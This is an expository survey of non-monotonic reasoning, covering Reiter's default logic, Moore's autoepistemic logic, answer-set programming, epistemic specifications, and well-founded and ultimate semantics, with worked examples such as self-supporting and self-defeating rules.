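Etherington (1983), in *Formalizing Non-Monotonic Reasoning Systems*, gives a cycle of three semi-normal defaults with no extension. To make it concrete, suppose that you expect Ann at a party unless Ben comes, Ben unless Carla comes, and Carla unless Ann comes:

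- : Ann ∧ ¬Ben / Ann
- : Ben ∧ ¬Carla / Ben
- : Carla ∧ ¬Ann / Carla

| Guess: who comes | Defaults you may use | You then derive |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | all three | Ann, Ben and Carla |
| Ann | Ann's and Ben's | Ann and Ben |
| Ann and Ben | Ben's | Ben |
| Ann, Ben and Carla | none | nobody |

The remaining guesses are like the second and third rows with the names exchanged, so no guess returns itself. A guess with one guest always returns two guests, and a guess with two always returns one.

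Semi-normal defaults rule out direct self-defeat. If we add the conclusion p to the justification of ": ¬p / p", the justification becomes p ∧ ¬p, which is never consistent, so the default never applies. The cycle is still self-defeating, but over three steps. A cycle of only two guests, each expected unless the other comes, would have two extensions, as with the two-way pair.

Etherington thought the example somewhat artificial and could not find a natural situation with the same pattern. He proved that semi-normal theories without cycles of this general kind always have an extension, and he considered such theories sufficient for many common applications. A theory with a cycle can still have extensions, as the two-guest theory does.

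### From defaults to sentences about belief

Defaults are rules, while the premises of Moore's logic are sentences, so comparing the two logics requires a translation. Konolige (1988), in *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic*, proposed the one that the notation suggests:

α : β / γ becomes Lα ∧ ¬L¬β → γ

In words, if the agent believes α and does not believe ¬β, then γ. Every extension of a default theory corresponds to an expansion of its translation, but some expansions correspond to no extension, contrary to Konolige's original argument that the two match exactly. Brewka and colleagues give the default A : B / A as a counterexample. It has one extension, which does not contain A. Its translation, LA ∧ ¬L¬B → A, has a second expansion in which the agent believes A because it believes A.

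Prerequisites alone cause the mismatch. If no default in a theory has a prerequisite, extensions and expansions correspond exactly, which is why Moore and Reiter agree about the self-defeating rule and the two-way pair. Konolige responded by placing a stronger groundedness condition on expansions, but whether an expansion met it could depend on how the theory was written.

Gottlob (1995), in *Translating Default Logic into Standard Autoepistemic Logic*, proved that no modular translation of default logic works with Moore's original definition. A translation is modular if we can translate each default on its own and then combine the results. Since no such translation works, no sentence of Moore's logic can serve as the meaning of a single default. Gottlob did find a polynomial-time translation that preserves the belief sets, but its translation of each default depends on the rest of the theory.

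The default "p : / q" is harmless by itself, but together with "q : / p" it forms a loop. In Moore's logic, the corresponding sentences allow the agent to believe both p and q, each supported only by the other. A translation that blocks such loops has to take account of the other defaults, but a modular translation considers only one default at a time.

In *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński kept Konolige's translation but changed the semantics it has to match. They separated each logic's notation from its test for belief sets and found that either notation works with either test.

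| | Moore's test: check all conditions against the finished set | Reiter's test: derive prerequisites, check justifications against the finished set |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | weak extensions | Reiter's extensions |
| Sentences with L | Moore's expansions | stable extensions |

Konolige's translation turns each entry in the upper row into the one below it, without exception. The earlier attempts had compared Reiter's extensions with Moore's expansions, which lie on a diagonal of the table. (Each logic also has two further kinds of belief set, one of them the well-founded kind, and the translation matches those as well.)

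Applying Reiter's test to Moore's logic gives stable extensions. The agent guesses a set B of possible worlds, then starts from the set of all worlds. It evaluates conditions of the form Lα over the worlds that currently remain, and conditions of the form ¬Lβ over B. It removes every world in which a premise is false, and repeats this until it can remove no more. B is a stable extension if the remaining worlds are exactly those in B.

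For Lp → p, suppose the agent guesses that only the world where p is true is possible. It starts with both worlds, and Lp is false because p is false in one of them. The rule is therefore true in both worlds, so the agent removes neither. It ends with two worlds instead of one, and the guess fails. In Moore's test, the agent evaluates Lp over the guess and immediately removes the world where p is false.

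The realignment shows that Reiter's and Moore's logics share a language in which L can have the same meaning, and that they differ in which sets of beliefs they allow. This is consistent with Gottlob's theorem, which still holds for Reiter's extensions and Moore's expansions.

### L as "is a theorem of this very theory"

Denecker and colleagues go further and conclude from the realignment that Reiter had formalized statements about a theory's own theorems, and had done so better than Moore. On their reading of L, the rule LA ∧ ¬L¬B → C means that C holds if A is a theorem of the theory that contains the rule and ¬B is not.

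Reiter started from the generalization "most birds can fly", but his default "bird : flies / flies" expresses a rule about what the reasoner has not derived. Reiter and Criscuolo describe the goal as representing facts of the form "most A's are B's", where "most" means "typically" and not merely a statistical majority, so the form of the default does not mean that Reiter set out to study self-knowledge.

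The correct answer is least in doubt for theories without conditions of the form ¬Lβ. For these, Reiter's test returns exactly what the agent can derive in stages, while Moore's may also accept larger sets, as it does for Lp → p. When a theory has such conditions, Reiter's agent has to guess which of them hold and then derives its conclusions in stages as before. His logic thus extends ordinary derivation to theories that refer to what cannot be derived from them.

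This is a good argument if L means "is a theorem", but not for cases like the placebo. Even for theorems, Denecker and colleagues consider the well-founded construction more faithful than Reiter's logic because it requires no guess. When that construction settles every question, though, its result is also the only extension. They hold that the self-defeating rule is not a sensible theory about its own theorems, because one cannot consistently say what information it contains.

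### What default logic misses about "most"

If Reiter's defaults are statements about theorems, they should sometimes fail to express "most A's are B's". Denecker and colleagues give an example. Most Swedes are blond, and most Japanese people have black hair. Nobody is both Swedish and Japanese, and nobody has both hair colors. You know only that Boris is Swedish or Japanese. It seems reasonable to conclude that his hair is blond or black.

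With the defaults "Swedish : blond / blond" and "Japanese : black / black", the agent concludes nothing about his hair. To use the first default it must derive that Boris is Swedish, and to use the second it must derive that he is Japanese. It can derive only the disjunction. Someone would have to add a combined default by hand:

Swedish ∨ Japanese : blond ∨ black / blond ∨ black

If you then learn that Boris has black hair, you would guess that he is Japanese, and this inference needs yet another default.

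One could instead move the prerequisites into the conclusions, as in ": Swedish → blond / Swedish → blond", and do the same for the Japanese default. The agent can then assume both conditionals and conclude that Boris's hair is blond or black. When it learns that his hair is black, it concludes that he is not Swedish and so is Japanese. Brewka and colleagues confirm that normal defaults without prerequisites generally permit such reasoning from a disjunction.

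But the agent can now use every such default backwards. "Most people are not famous" becomes the assumption "if Boris is a person, he is not famous", so an agent that knows only that Boris is famous concludes that he is not a person. A prerequisite prevents this because the agent must derive that Boris is a person before it can use the default. The same requirement blocks the reasonable inference about his hair, and it also stops a belief from supporting itself.

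In the Nixon example, two defaults apply to one man and lead to opposite conclusions, though it would arguably be more rational to draw neither. "Most A's are B's" can also differ in truth value from "any A that I do not know to be an exception is a B." If few A's are B's but the agent knows every exception, the first statement is false and the second is true.

Denecker and colleagues hold that the agent is right to conclude nothing about Boris's hair. The defaults state what follows if "Boris is Swedish" or "Boris is Japanese" is a theorem, and neither is. The example therefore counts against default logic as an account of "most" but not as an account of an agent's own theorems. Denecker and colleagues also give cases in which a default expresses exactly what the speaker means. For example, if a customs database records nationality only for passengers who are not American, the agent may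 conclude that a passenger with no entry is American. That conclusion rests on a convention about what the database contains, not on a claim about most passengers.

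## Answer sets and negation as failure in logic programs

A logic program is a list of if-then rules, and logicians call its belief sets answer sets. Like Reiter's extensions, answer sets exclude beliefs supported only by themselves, but they grew out of programming practice. In 1975 the developers of the programming language Prolog added an inference rule called negation as failure, which concludes "not p" when the search for a proof of p fails. This was invalid under the reading of programs accepted at the time, because rules of the form "p if q" never imply that anything is false, but many of the conclusions were sensible. Logicians then looked for a meaning of programs that would justify those conclusions, as Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017) recount in *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming*.

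Michael Gelfond proposed in 1987 to read "not p" as Moore's ¬Lp, "the agent does not derive p". A year later he and Vladimir Lifschitz published a definition that captures this reading without using L. Shen and Eiter say in *Refining Gelfond's Rationality Principle* (2025) that this definition is now the commonly agreed one for simple programs.

### Guess, simplify, derive, compare

A rule has the form

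h ← b₁, …, bₘ, not c₁, …, not cₙ

In a rule, the conclusion h, called the head, is on the left, and the conditions are on the right, separated by commas that mean "and". Each letter stands for an atom, a sentence without logical parts. A rule without conditions is a fact. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) paraphrases the rule A ← B, not C as "derive A if one can derive B and cannot derive C."

If no rule contains "not", step-by-step derivation works, and it yields the program's least model, the smallest set of atoms that satisfies all the rules. Gelfond and Lifschitz reduced every other program to this case:

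1. Guess a set I of atoms.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition "not c" where c is in I.
3. Delete the "not" conditions from the rules that are left. The result is the reduct of the program.
4. Compute the least model of the reduct.
5. If it is the same as I, then I is an answer set, also called a stable model.

Take a robot in front of a door, with four rules:

1. locked ← not guard
2. open ← not locked
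3. guard ← lit
4. lit ← guard

The robot concludes that the door is locked unless it derives that a guard is on duty, and it opens the door unless it derives that the door is locked. A guard is on duty if the guardroom is lit, and the guardroom is lit if a guard is on duty. These last two rules contain no "not", so they are part of every reduct.

| Guess | Rule 1 in the reduct | Rule 2 in the reduct | Least model | Answer set? |
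|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | fact: locked | fact: open | locked, open | no |
| open | fact: locked | fact: open | locked, open | no |
| locked | fact: locked | deleted | locked | yes |
| open, guard, lit | deleted | fact: open | open | no |

Under the last guess, the robot would open the door because a guard is on duty, but its only evidence for the guard is the light, and its only evidence for the light is the guard. The reduct still contains this loop, but the robot can't use it without first deriving "guard" or "lit" some other way, and no rule allows that. So no guess containing "guard" or "lit" can pass, and {locked} is the only answer set.

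François Fages gave an equivalent test in 1994. A set of atoms that satisfies the rules is an answer set if we can order its atoms so that each is the head of a rule whose conditions all hold and whose positive conditions (those without "not") come earlier in the order. Shen and Eiter call such a set well-supported.

As a logic program, the self-supporting rule is p ← p. It contains no "not", so it is its own reduct. Its least model is the empty set, which is therefore its only answer set.

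The self-defeating rule becomes p ← not p. If the agent guesses {p}, it deletes the rule and derives nothing. If it guesses the empty set, the rule becomes the fact p. Neither guess matches what the agent derives from it, so there is no answer set.

The two-way pair becomes q ← not p and p ← not q. Guessing {p} deletes the first rule and turns the second into the fact p, so the result matches the guess and {p} is an answer set. The same reasoning makes {q} an answer set. Guessing the empty set yields both atoms, and guessing {p, q} yields none, so neither guess matches its result and the pair has exactly two answer sets.

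These results depend on treating the arrow as a rule of inference. Shen and Eiter point out that in classical logic ¬p → p implies p, and ¬p → q is equivalent to ¬q → p. Under that reading, the self-defeating rule would prove p, and the two rules in the two-way pair would say the same thing.

### The match with Reiter and with Moore

To turn a program into a default theory, we make the positive conditions prerequisites and the negated ones justifications, so that h ← b, not c becomes the default b : ¬c / h. The program's answer sets are then the sets of atoms in the theory's extensions, because the reduct and Reiter's Γ both use the guess to settle the negated conditions and leave the agent to derive the positive ones. Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux proposed a semantics for programs based on default logic, and Denecker and colleagues report that it turned out to coincide with Gelfond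 and Lifschitz's.

The match with Moore's logic depends on how programs are translated. In *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories*, Gelfond replaced each "not c" with ¬Lc and left the positive conditions unchanged. He proved that for stratified programs, in which no atom depends on its own absence, the translation has exactly one expansion and gives the same answers as the program. With the 1988 definition, the correspondence covers all programs of this form, including those with several answer sets or none.

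It would fail if we also put an L in front of the positive conditions, as Konolige did for defaults:

| | Translation of h ← b, not c | Translation of p ← p | Belief sets for p ← p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reiter | b : ¬c / h | p : / p | one, without p |
| Moore, Gelfond's translation | b ∧ ¬Lc → h | p → p | one, without p |
| Moore, with L on positive conditions | Lb ∧ ¬Lc → h | Lp → p | two, with and without p |

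Gelfond's translation turns p ← p into a tautology, which adds nothing to what can be derived. The agreement with Moore is therefore limited, because the translation never gives his agent a premise of the form Lp → p and so never uses the feature of his logic that permits self-support. If "derive A if one can derive B" is taken literally, the condition is LB, and then only Reiter's test gives the right answer sets.

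### "No train known" and "known: no train"

An answer set describes what an agent believes, and an atom outside it is one that the agent does not believe, which is different from one that is false. Denecker and colleagues illustrate the point with a man who has lost contact with his family in an earthquake. Let P mean that he is unhappy and Q that his family is safe. The program P ← not Q has one answer set, {P}. On Gelfond and Lifschitz's reading, the man is unhappy because he does not know that his family is safe, and they may well be. Other logicians read a program as a definition of its atoms, with "not" as ordinary negation. Since the program has no rule for Q, his family is then not safe. Both readings give the same output, so two programmers can run the same program and disagree about what it means. (The second reading is one of the ideas behind the well-founded semantics.)

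On the first reading, the agent needs a way to believe that something is false. Gelfond and Lifschitz added one in 1991, a second negation that logicians call explicit, strong or classical. It is written ¬p here. An example by John McCarthy shows the difference. A school bus may cross the railway tracks if no train is coming, and a programmer could write this in two ways:

- cross ← not train
- cross ← ¬train

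Under the first rule, the driver crosses if they have not derived that a train is coming, even if they have not looked. Under the second, they cross only if they have derived that no train is coming. With no further information, the first program's answer set is {cross} and the second's is empty. If we add the fact ¬train, the second program's answer set becomes {¬train, cross}. Using L, we can write the two conditions as ¬L train and L¬train.

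The definition of the reduct stays the same. The agent treats ¬train as one more atom, and we discard any answer set that contains both an atom and its explicit negation.

The bus makes "not" look like the careless option, but an agent with only ¬ could not act on its own ignorance. Denecker and colleagues take up Gelfond and Lifschitz's example of a school that awards scholarships. Students with high grades are eligible, and so are minority students with fair grades. Students whose grades are neither high nor fair are not eligible. The school interviews anyone whose case it cannot decide:

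interview ← not eligible, not ¬eligible

Mary has high grades, so the school derives that she is eligible. It knows that Brit belongs to a minority but has no record of her grades, so it invites her. It also invites David, who has fair grades and does not belong to a minority, because the policy does not settle whether such students are eligible.

The rule ¬p ← not p combines the two negations and lets the agent conclude that p is false if it has not derived p. Reiter called this the closed world assumption. A programmer can include the rule where the agent's information is complete, as with a full train timetable, and omit it where facts may be missing, as when fog obscures the tracks.

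### Constraints and choice rules

A constraint is a rule without a head. For example, "← flies, penguin" excludes every answer set in which something is a penguin and flies. Constraints add nothing to the language, because a self-defeating rule has the same effect. If f is an atom that occurs nowhere else, the rule

f ← flies, penguin, not f

is harmless as long as one of the first two conditions fails. If both hold, it reduces to f ← not f, and no answer set is possible.

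Adding a constraint to a program can only remove answer sets. The program p ← p has one answer set, the empty set. The constraint "← not p" rules out any answer set in which the agent does not believe p. Adding it to the program leaves no answer sets, because it removes the empty set without giving the agent a way to derive p.

A choice rule, written {p}, gives the agent that freedom. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (2026) equates the rule's head with "p or not p", so the rule by itself has two answer sets, one with p and one without. Adding the constraint "← not p" leaves only the one with p.

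The rule p ← not not p has the same effect, and *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) contrasts it with p ← p, which has only the empty answer set. The two negations, which would cancel in classical logic, change when the agent checks the condition. It has to derive a plain p step by step, but it checks "not not p" against the finished guess, as Moore's agent checks Lp. Gelfond's translation confirms this by turning p ← not not p into ¬¬Lp → p, which is equivalent to Lp → p and has Moore's two expansions. A programmer can thus choose whether p may support itself by writing one rule or the other.

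Programmers typically use choice rules to generate candidates and constraints to eliminate the bad ones. For the two doors, they could write {left} and {right}, which allow four combinations, and then add "← left, right" and "← not left, not right". The two remaining answer sets are alternative plans, and the program does not rank them.

### Conditions on all answer sets at once

In 1991 Gelfond and Lifschitz also allowed rule heads such as "p or q". An answer set must then be a minimal model of the reduct, one from which we cannot remove any atoms without violating a rule. The program "p or q" has the answer sets {p} and {q}.

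When a program has several answer sets, "not" no longer expresses everything that an agent fails to know, because the agent checks it within one answer set at a time. Suppose the agent is told that at least one of Dana and Eli has a key to a room, and it applies the closed world assumption to both of them and to Farid, who works in the same building. In one answer set only Dana has a key, and in the other only Eli does. Both answer sets exclude the possibility that Dana and Eli each have a key, even though what the agent was told allows it.

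Gelfond's epistemic specifications, also from 1991, solve this with conditions that refer to the whole collection of answer sets. Lp (Gelfond writes K for L) now holds if p is in every answer set, and Mp holds if p is in at least one. The closed world assumption becomes ¬p ← not Mp, so the agent denies only what is true in no answer set. It concludes that Farid has no key and leaves open whether Dana and Eli both do.

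*Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (Fandinno, Faber and Gelfond, 2021) describes an application to computer security. An attacker may be able to take over a machine through either of two services, depending on access rights that the administrator does not know. The administrator can close either service or both, and wants to guarantee that no takeover can happen. An ordinary program with the constraint "← takeover" would accept leaving both open, since in some answer sets the attacker lacks the access rights. The constraint "← M takeover" rejects every plan under which a takeover occurs in at least one answer set, so it accepts only closing both services.

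Because these conditions refer to all answer sets, the agent has to guess a whole collection of them. It replaces each Lp and Mp with "true" or "false" according to the guess and computes all answer sets of the resulting program. If they are exactly the sets it guessed, the collection is a world view.

### World views that support themselves

The rule p ← Lp has two world views under this definition, just as Lp → p has two expansions in Moore's logic. One contains only the empty answer set. The other contains only {p}, because guessing {p} makes Lp true and turns the rule into the fact p. World views therefore allow the self-supporting belief that Gelfond and Lifschitz had excluded from answer sets.

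Fandinno and colleagues recall that this surprised the inventors. Gelfond tried for a few years to repair the definition, gave up, and returned to it in 2011. Programmers are unlikely to write p ← Lp, but ordinary rules can produce the same loop. Suppose the agent infers that a water tank is contaminated if the agent knows that a tank draining into it is contaminated. Tank A is contaminated and drains into B, while C and D drain into each other. In one world view, the agent believes all four are contaminated.

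Gelfond's repair of 2011 replaces a true condition Lp by p instead of deleting it. The rule p ← Lp becomes p ← p, and the unwanted world view disappears. But the repair fails for three rules together:

- p or q
- p ← Lq
- q ← Lp

If the agent guesses that {p, q} is the only answer set, the last two rules become p ← q and q ← p. Whichever atom "p or q" makes true, the other then follows, which confirms the guess. But the first rule supports only one of the two atoms at a time, and each of the other rules supports its atom only if the agent already knows the other one.

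Other logicians proposed further definitions and tested each on examples of this kind. They disagree even about p ← Mp, "if p is possible, then p". Kahl and his co-authors argued in 2015 that the agent should believe p, because possibility is easy to establish, while Su and co-authors hold that it should not.

*Founded World Views with Autoepistemic Equilibrium Logic* replaced case-by-case judgments with a general condition, foundedness. A world view is unfounded if any of its answer sets contains atoms that no rule justifies. A rule justifies an atom only if the rule's conditions hold without relying on the unjustified atoms, either directly or through L, and no other atom in its head is in the answer set. In the example with three rules, "p or q" cannot justify p because q is also in the answer set, and the other two rules rely on each other's conclusions. Fandinno and colleagues show that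 the original definition and four of its successors violate the condition. The 2019 paper gives a semantics that satisfies it.

Shen and Eiter argue that foundedness excludes too much. Their first counterexample does not even need L:

- a or b
- a or c
- ← not a
- ← not c

Shen and Eiter expect the answer set {a, c}, since an agent can meet both constraints by picking a from the first rule and c from the second. Under the standard definition the program has no answer set, because {a} alone already satisfies the two disjunctions, which makes c superfluous and therefore unfounded. They would require only that answer sets be well-supported, in a version of Fages's ordering extended to disjunctions and L, and that the agent assume as little as possible.

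This would not readmit the belief that started the dispute, since Shen and Eiter's semantics also rejects the world view of p ← Lp that contains p. *A New Well-Supported Semantics for Description Logic Programs* (2026) takes a similar position for a related language. It starts from a program with two answer sets and keeps only the empty one, because the other contains an atom that is true only by circular justification. The remaining disagreement is about atoms like c, which a disjunction allows and a constraint requires.

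Shen and Eiter concede that nobody can prove formally which semantics matches every problem that people write programs for. In their practical example, a holding company has to decide which subsidiaries to keep. Each disjunction gives the company a choice, so it can keep c because it needs c. If the rules instead describe who has a key, the agent's need for Eli to have one is no evidence that he does. Foundedness is the right condition for programs that describe facts in this way, and a programmer who wants to model decisions like the company's can write the choices explicitly with choice rules.

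## Well-founded semantics and questions left undecided

In the logics of Moore and Reiter and in answer-set semantics, an agent guesses a complete belief set and then checks it. Under well-founded semantics, the agent starts with every question open, settles a question only when nothing it settles later can overturn the answer, and leaves the rest undecided. Every theory then has exactly one result, which may be incomplete. Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf introduced the idea for logic programs in 1988. Chitta Baral and V. S. Subrahmanian extended it to default logic, and Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński later extended it to Moore's logic.

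### Three truth values

In Moore's possible-worlds version, the agent's state of belief is the set of worlds it considers possible. A partial belief state instead divides the worlds into possible, impossible and undecided.

In ordinary ignorance, the agent considers both a world with p and a world without p possible, so it does not believe p and knows that it does not. If the world without p is undecided instead, the agent may not know whether it believes p. *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic* calls this "meta-ignorance". Moore's expansions contain no meta-ignorance, because each expansion contains either Lφ or ¬Lφ for every sentence φ.

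In a partial belief state, Lp is

- true if p is true in every world that is possible or undecided,
- false if p is false in at least one possible world,
- undecided otherwise.

For the other connectives, the agent uses truth tables that Stephen Kleene published in 1952, which rank "undecided" between "false" and "true". A disjunction takes the higher of its two values and a conjunction takes the lower. Negation swaps "true" and "false" and leaves "undecided" unchanged. Since A → B means "¬A or B", a rule with an undecided condition is true if its conclusion is true and undecided if its conclusion is false.

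An agent can safely act on these values, because once a formula is true or false, it keeps that value however the agent settles the remaining worlds.

### The Kripke-Kleene construction

The simplest construction uses only these tables:

1. Mark every world as undecided.
2. Evaluate the premises in each undecided world. If they are all true there, mark the world as possible. If one of them is false there, mark it as impossible.
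3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

Denecker and colleagues proved that the agent reaches the same result whichever worlds it settles first. The name also refers to Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which leaves "this sentence is true" without a truth value.

The construction treats the self-supporting rule Lp → p in much the same way. Lp starts undecided. The rule is true in the world with p, so that world becomes possible. In the world without p, the condition is undecided and the conclusion is false, so the rule is undecided and that world's status does not change. Lp therefore remains undecided, and the agent stops without knowing whether it derives p.

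This is too cautious, since ordinary step-by-step derivation is safe for this rule and never yields p. Denecker and colleagues trace the problem to the equal treatment of knowledge and ignorance. The agent reasonably needs an argument to rule a world out, but it also needs one to keep a world as possible.

### Ignorance without an argument

The well-founded construction adds one kind of step, which the agent may take at any point. The agent picks some undecided worlds, marks them all as possible, and evaluates the premises again. It keeps the marks if the premises are true in all of those worlds and removes them otherwise.

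For the self-supporting rule, the agent picks the world where p is false. Once that world counts as possible, Lp is false, so the rule is true there and the mark stays. The agent now considers both worlds possible and does not derive p.

The step resembles a guess, but the agent never has to choose between successful guesses. Every order of steps leads to the same final state. The step also cannot give the agent a new belief about the world, since it only adds possible worlds.

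The theory Lp ↔ q shows how assumed ignorance can lead to knowledge. Suppose a warning light is on (q) exactly if the agent derives that the door is locked (p). The agent has no information about the door, so it should conclude that the light is off. The Kripke-Kleene construction never gets started, because Lp is undecided and the equivalence is therefore undecided in all four worlds. The well-founded construction settles all of them:

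| Step | Neither p nor q | p only | q only | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Assume ignorance about the two worlds without q | possible | possible | undecided | undecided |
| Evaluate the premise again | possible | possible | impossible | impossible |

After the second step, p is false in a possible world, so Lp is false. The equivalence is then true in both worlds without q, which confirms the assumption, and false in both worlds with q. The agent ends up believing ¬q and having no opinion about p.

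The construction also corrects the mistake in the alarm theory from the first section (P, ¬LP → Q, LQ → Q). The agent first rules out every world without P, which makes LP true, so ¬LP → Q no longer applies. Only the world with P and without Q is still undecided, and the agent can consistently mark it as possible. It therefore believes P but neither Q nor ¬Q.

The extra step fails for the self-defeating rule ¬Lp → p. The Kripke-Kleene construction leaves the agent in the same state as it did for the self-supporting rule, where the world without p is undecided. If the agent now marks that world as possible, Lp becomes false and the rule requires p, but p is false in that world. The agent has to withdraw the mark, so Lp stays undecided.

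The two-way pair, ¬Lp → q and ¬Lq → p, also stays undecided. The world where both p and q are true is possible, since both rules are true there whatever the agent believes. The agent cannot determine whether any other world is possible. For example, the world where only p is true is possible only if Lp is true, but the agent cannot establish Lp until it rules out the worlds where p is false.

### Four kinds of fixed point from one operator

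In *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics*, Denecker and colleagues derive both of these constructions, as well as the logics of Moore and Reiter, from a single operator. A partial belief state can be written as a pair (N, C), where N contains the worlds the agent has not ruled out and C contains the worlds it has marked as possible. N gives a cautious estimate of what the agent believes, and C gives a generous one. The state is complete if N = C.

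The operator D takes a partial belief state, evaluates the premises in every world, and returns the resulting state. Its fixed points directly give two semantics. The complete ones are Moore's expansions, and the one that decides the fewest questions is the Kripke-Kleene result.

The other two use an operator R derived from D. R(B) is the set of worlds that remain when the agent runs the test for stable extensions, described in the section on default logic, with B as its guess. Reiter's extensions are therefore the sets with R(B) = B. For the well-founded result, the agent starts with N containing all worlds and C containing none, and repeatedly replaces

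(N, C) by (R(C), R(N))

until the pair stops changing.

For the two-way pair, R returns all worlds if B contains only the world where p and q are both true, and it returns only that world if B contains all worlds. The staged procedure in the first section alternated forever between these two states, placing Jones in both rooms and then in neither. In the well-founded result, these states become the estimates N and C, and the agent leaves undecided exactly those questions on which it would have kept changing its mind.

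| | Lp → p | ¬Lp → p | ¬Lp → q, ¬Lq → p | Lp ↔ q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke-Kleene | Lp undecided | Lp undecided | Lp and Lq undecided | Lp and Lq undecided |
| Moore | two belief sets, with and without p | none | two, one with p and one with q | one, with ¬q |
| Reiter | one belief set, without p | none | two, one with p and one with q | one, with ¬q |
| Well-founded | p not derived | Lp undecided | Lp and Lq undecided | ¬q believed, p not derived |

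Denecker and colleagues proved that if Lφ is true in the well-founded result, φ belongs to every extension, and if Lφ is false, φ belongs to none. If the result is total, meaning it leaves no world undecided, it is the theory's only extension. The same relationships hold between the Kripke-Kleene result and Moore's expansions.

The converse fails, because a proposition can hold in every extension and still be undecided for the well-founded agent. Suppose we add the self-defeating rule ¬Lp → p to the two-way pair. This rules out the extension with q, because an agent that does not believe p would now have to conclude p. Only the extension with p remains, but the well-founded agent still leaves both p and q undecided because it does not test complete belief sets and so cannot find the answer by elimination.

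The mathematician Melvin Fitting had found the same arrangement for logic programs, where answer sets take the place of Reiter's extensions. The general theory is now called approximation fixpoint theory, and logicians are still extending it. *Paraconsistent Semantics for Extended Fuzzy Logic Programs via Approximation Fixpoint Theory* (2026), for example, extends it to programs with degrees of truth.

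### The case for one cautious result

The well-founded construction works well when premises are read as inference rules, because the agent reaches its conclusions by applying the rules instead of guessing what they will yield. The result is unique and, under standard assumptions, takes less computation to find than an extension.

Denecker and colleagues reject the view, held by some researchers, that an agent with incomplete knowledge needs several extensions. They argue that incomplete knowledge means the world could be in any of several states, which one belief state with several possible worlds already represents. Several belief states would represent "an agent that does not know what to believe".

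Mathematical definitions provide another argument for well-founded semantics. The definition "0 is even, and n + 1 is even if n is not" uses negation, but it is unambiguous because whether n + 1 is even depends only on whether n is. *Extending Classical Logic with Inductive Definitions* presents the well-founded model as the general mathematical principle behind such definitions. This supports using well-founded semantics for theories that define something step by step, but the two-way pair is not such a theory.

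eFLINT is a language for specifying norms, and some of its specifications have no single logical interpretation. According to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), its designers are exploring well-founded semantics because it gives every specification exactly one answer, which "summarises" the answer sets.

Denecker and colleagues recommend writing theories for which well-founded semantics and Reiter's semantics agree, but they do not insist on using the well-founded one. They accept that a programmer who deliberately leaves a conflict unresolved has to work with several extensions.

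### When the agent needs an answer

An agent facing two doors cannot learn from the well-founded result of the two-way pair which door it takes, or even that it takes one of them. Both extensions contain "p or q", but the disjunction is undecided because the agent has not ruled out a world where both are false. In planning, diagnosis and graph coloring, programmers write theories whose belief sets correspond to the different solutions. *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic* therefore considers multiple expansions desirable there and offers its three-valued result as a way to narrow the search for them.

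Leaving Lp undecided also limits what an agent can conclude about itself. If the agent stops with Lp undecided, it has not derived p. An observer can see this, but the agent must not add ¬Lp to its premises, because the self-defeating rule would then let it derive p. To keep its conclusions stable, it has to give up negative introspection for exactly those questions on which its rules conflict.

A related complaint is that the agent ignores conclusions on which all extensions agree. *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) uses a version of the Nixon example. As a Quaker, Nixon is presumably a dove, and as a Republican he is presumably a hawk. If doves and hawks both count as extremists, he is an extremist in both answer sets, but for different reasons. This is called a floating conclusion, and the well-founded agent does not draw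 it because it concludes neither that Nixon is a dove nor that he is a hawk.

Whether it should is disputed. *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* discusses a criticism of floating conclusions by the philosopher John Horty. One reason for doubt is that a conflict can discredit both sides. If one witness says that the thief left with a painting by the front door, and another says it was by the back door, their disagreement is a reason to distrust both about the painting. But this objection is weak in the case of the two doors. If the agent's designer wrote the rules to make it take one door or the other, and both lead outside, the agent has good reason to conclude that it will end up outside.

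### Reasoning by cases and the ultimate variant

In some theories, the agent misses a conclusion even though no conflict stands in its way. Denecker and colleagues give the example

Lp ∨ ¬Lp → p

The condition, Lp or ¬Lp, is a tautology, so p should follow whether or not the agent derives it. The rule is equivalent to the self-supporting and self-defeating rules taken together. But while Lp is undecided, Kleene's tables make ¬Lp undecided too, and therefore also the disjunction of the two. Whether the world without p is possible therefore stays undecided. The extra step does not help, because the rule is false in that world if the agent marks the world as possible. Reiter's test, which uses the same tables here, accepts no belief set, while Moore's accepts the one with p.

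Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Ultimate approximations in nonmonotonic knowledge representation systems*, fix this by replacing the tables with the most precise safe way to evaluate a partial state. The agent considers every complete belief state that the partial one still allows. A premise counts as true in a given world if it is true there under all of these belief states, and as false if it is false there under all of them. In the world without p, the example rule is false whether or not the agent believes p, so the agent rules that world out immediately and believes p. This "ultimate" semantics also makes p the only extension.

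Another advantage of the ultimate variant is that its result depends only on what the derivation steps do. Two logic programs therefore have the same ultimate result if one step of derivation gives the same atoms from either program, whatever set the agent starts with. This holds for {p ← p, p ← not p} and {p}, but the standard well-founded result leaves p undecided in the first program and makes it true in the second.

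In general, the extra precision makes results harder to compute. Denecker and colleagues consider the choice largely academic because, apart from their own artificial examples, they know of no reasonable theory in the literature that needs such reasoning by cases.

However, the ultimate variant does not supply the floating conclusions. For the two-way pair, the complete belief states the agent must consider include the one in which it believes both p and q. Neither rule applies there, so nothing rules out the world where both are false. No logic in the table accepts that belief state, but the agent cannot exclude it in advance.

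Vanbesien, Bogaerts and Denecker (2025), in *Approximation Fixpoint Theory with Refined Approximation Spaces*, discuss a simpler theory on which even the ultimate construction fails:

- q ↔ ¬Lp
- r ↔ ¬Lq

Nothing in the theory supports p, so the agent should not believe p. It should then conclude q and, because it believes q, ¬r. Moore's and Reiter's tests both confirm this belief set, but the well-founded agent settles none of these beliefs. To use its ignorance of p, it must first mark some world without p as possible. Whether such a world satisfies the second line depends on Lq, which the agent can settle only after using its ignorance of p.

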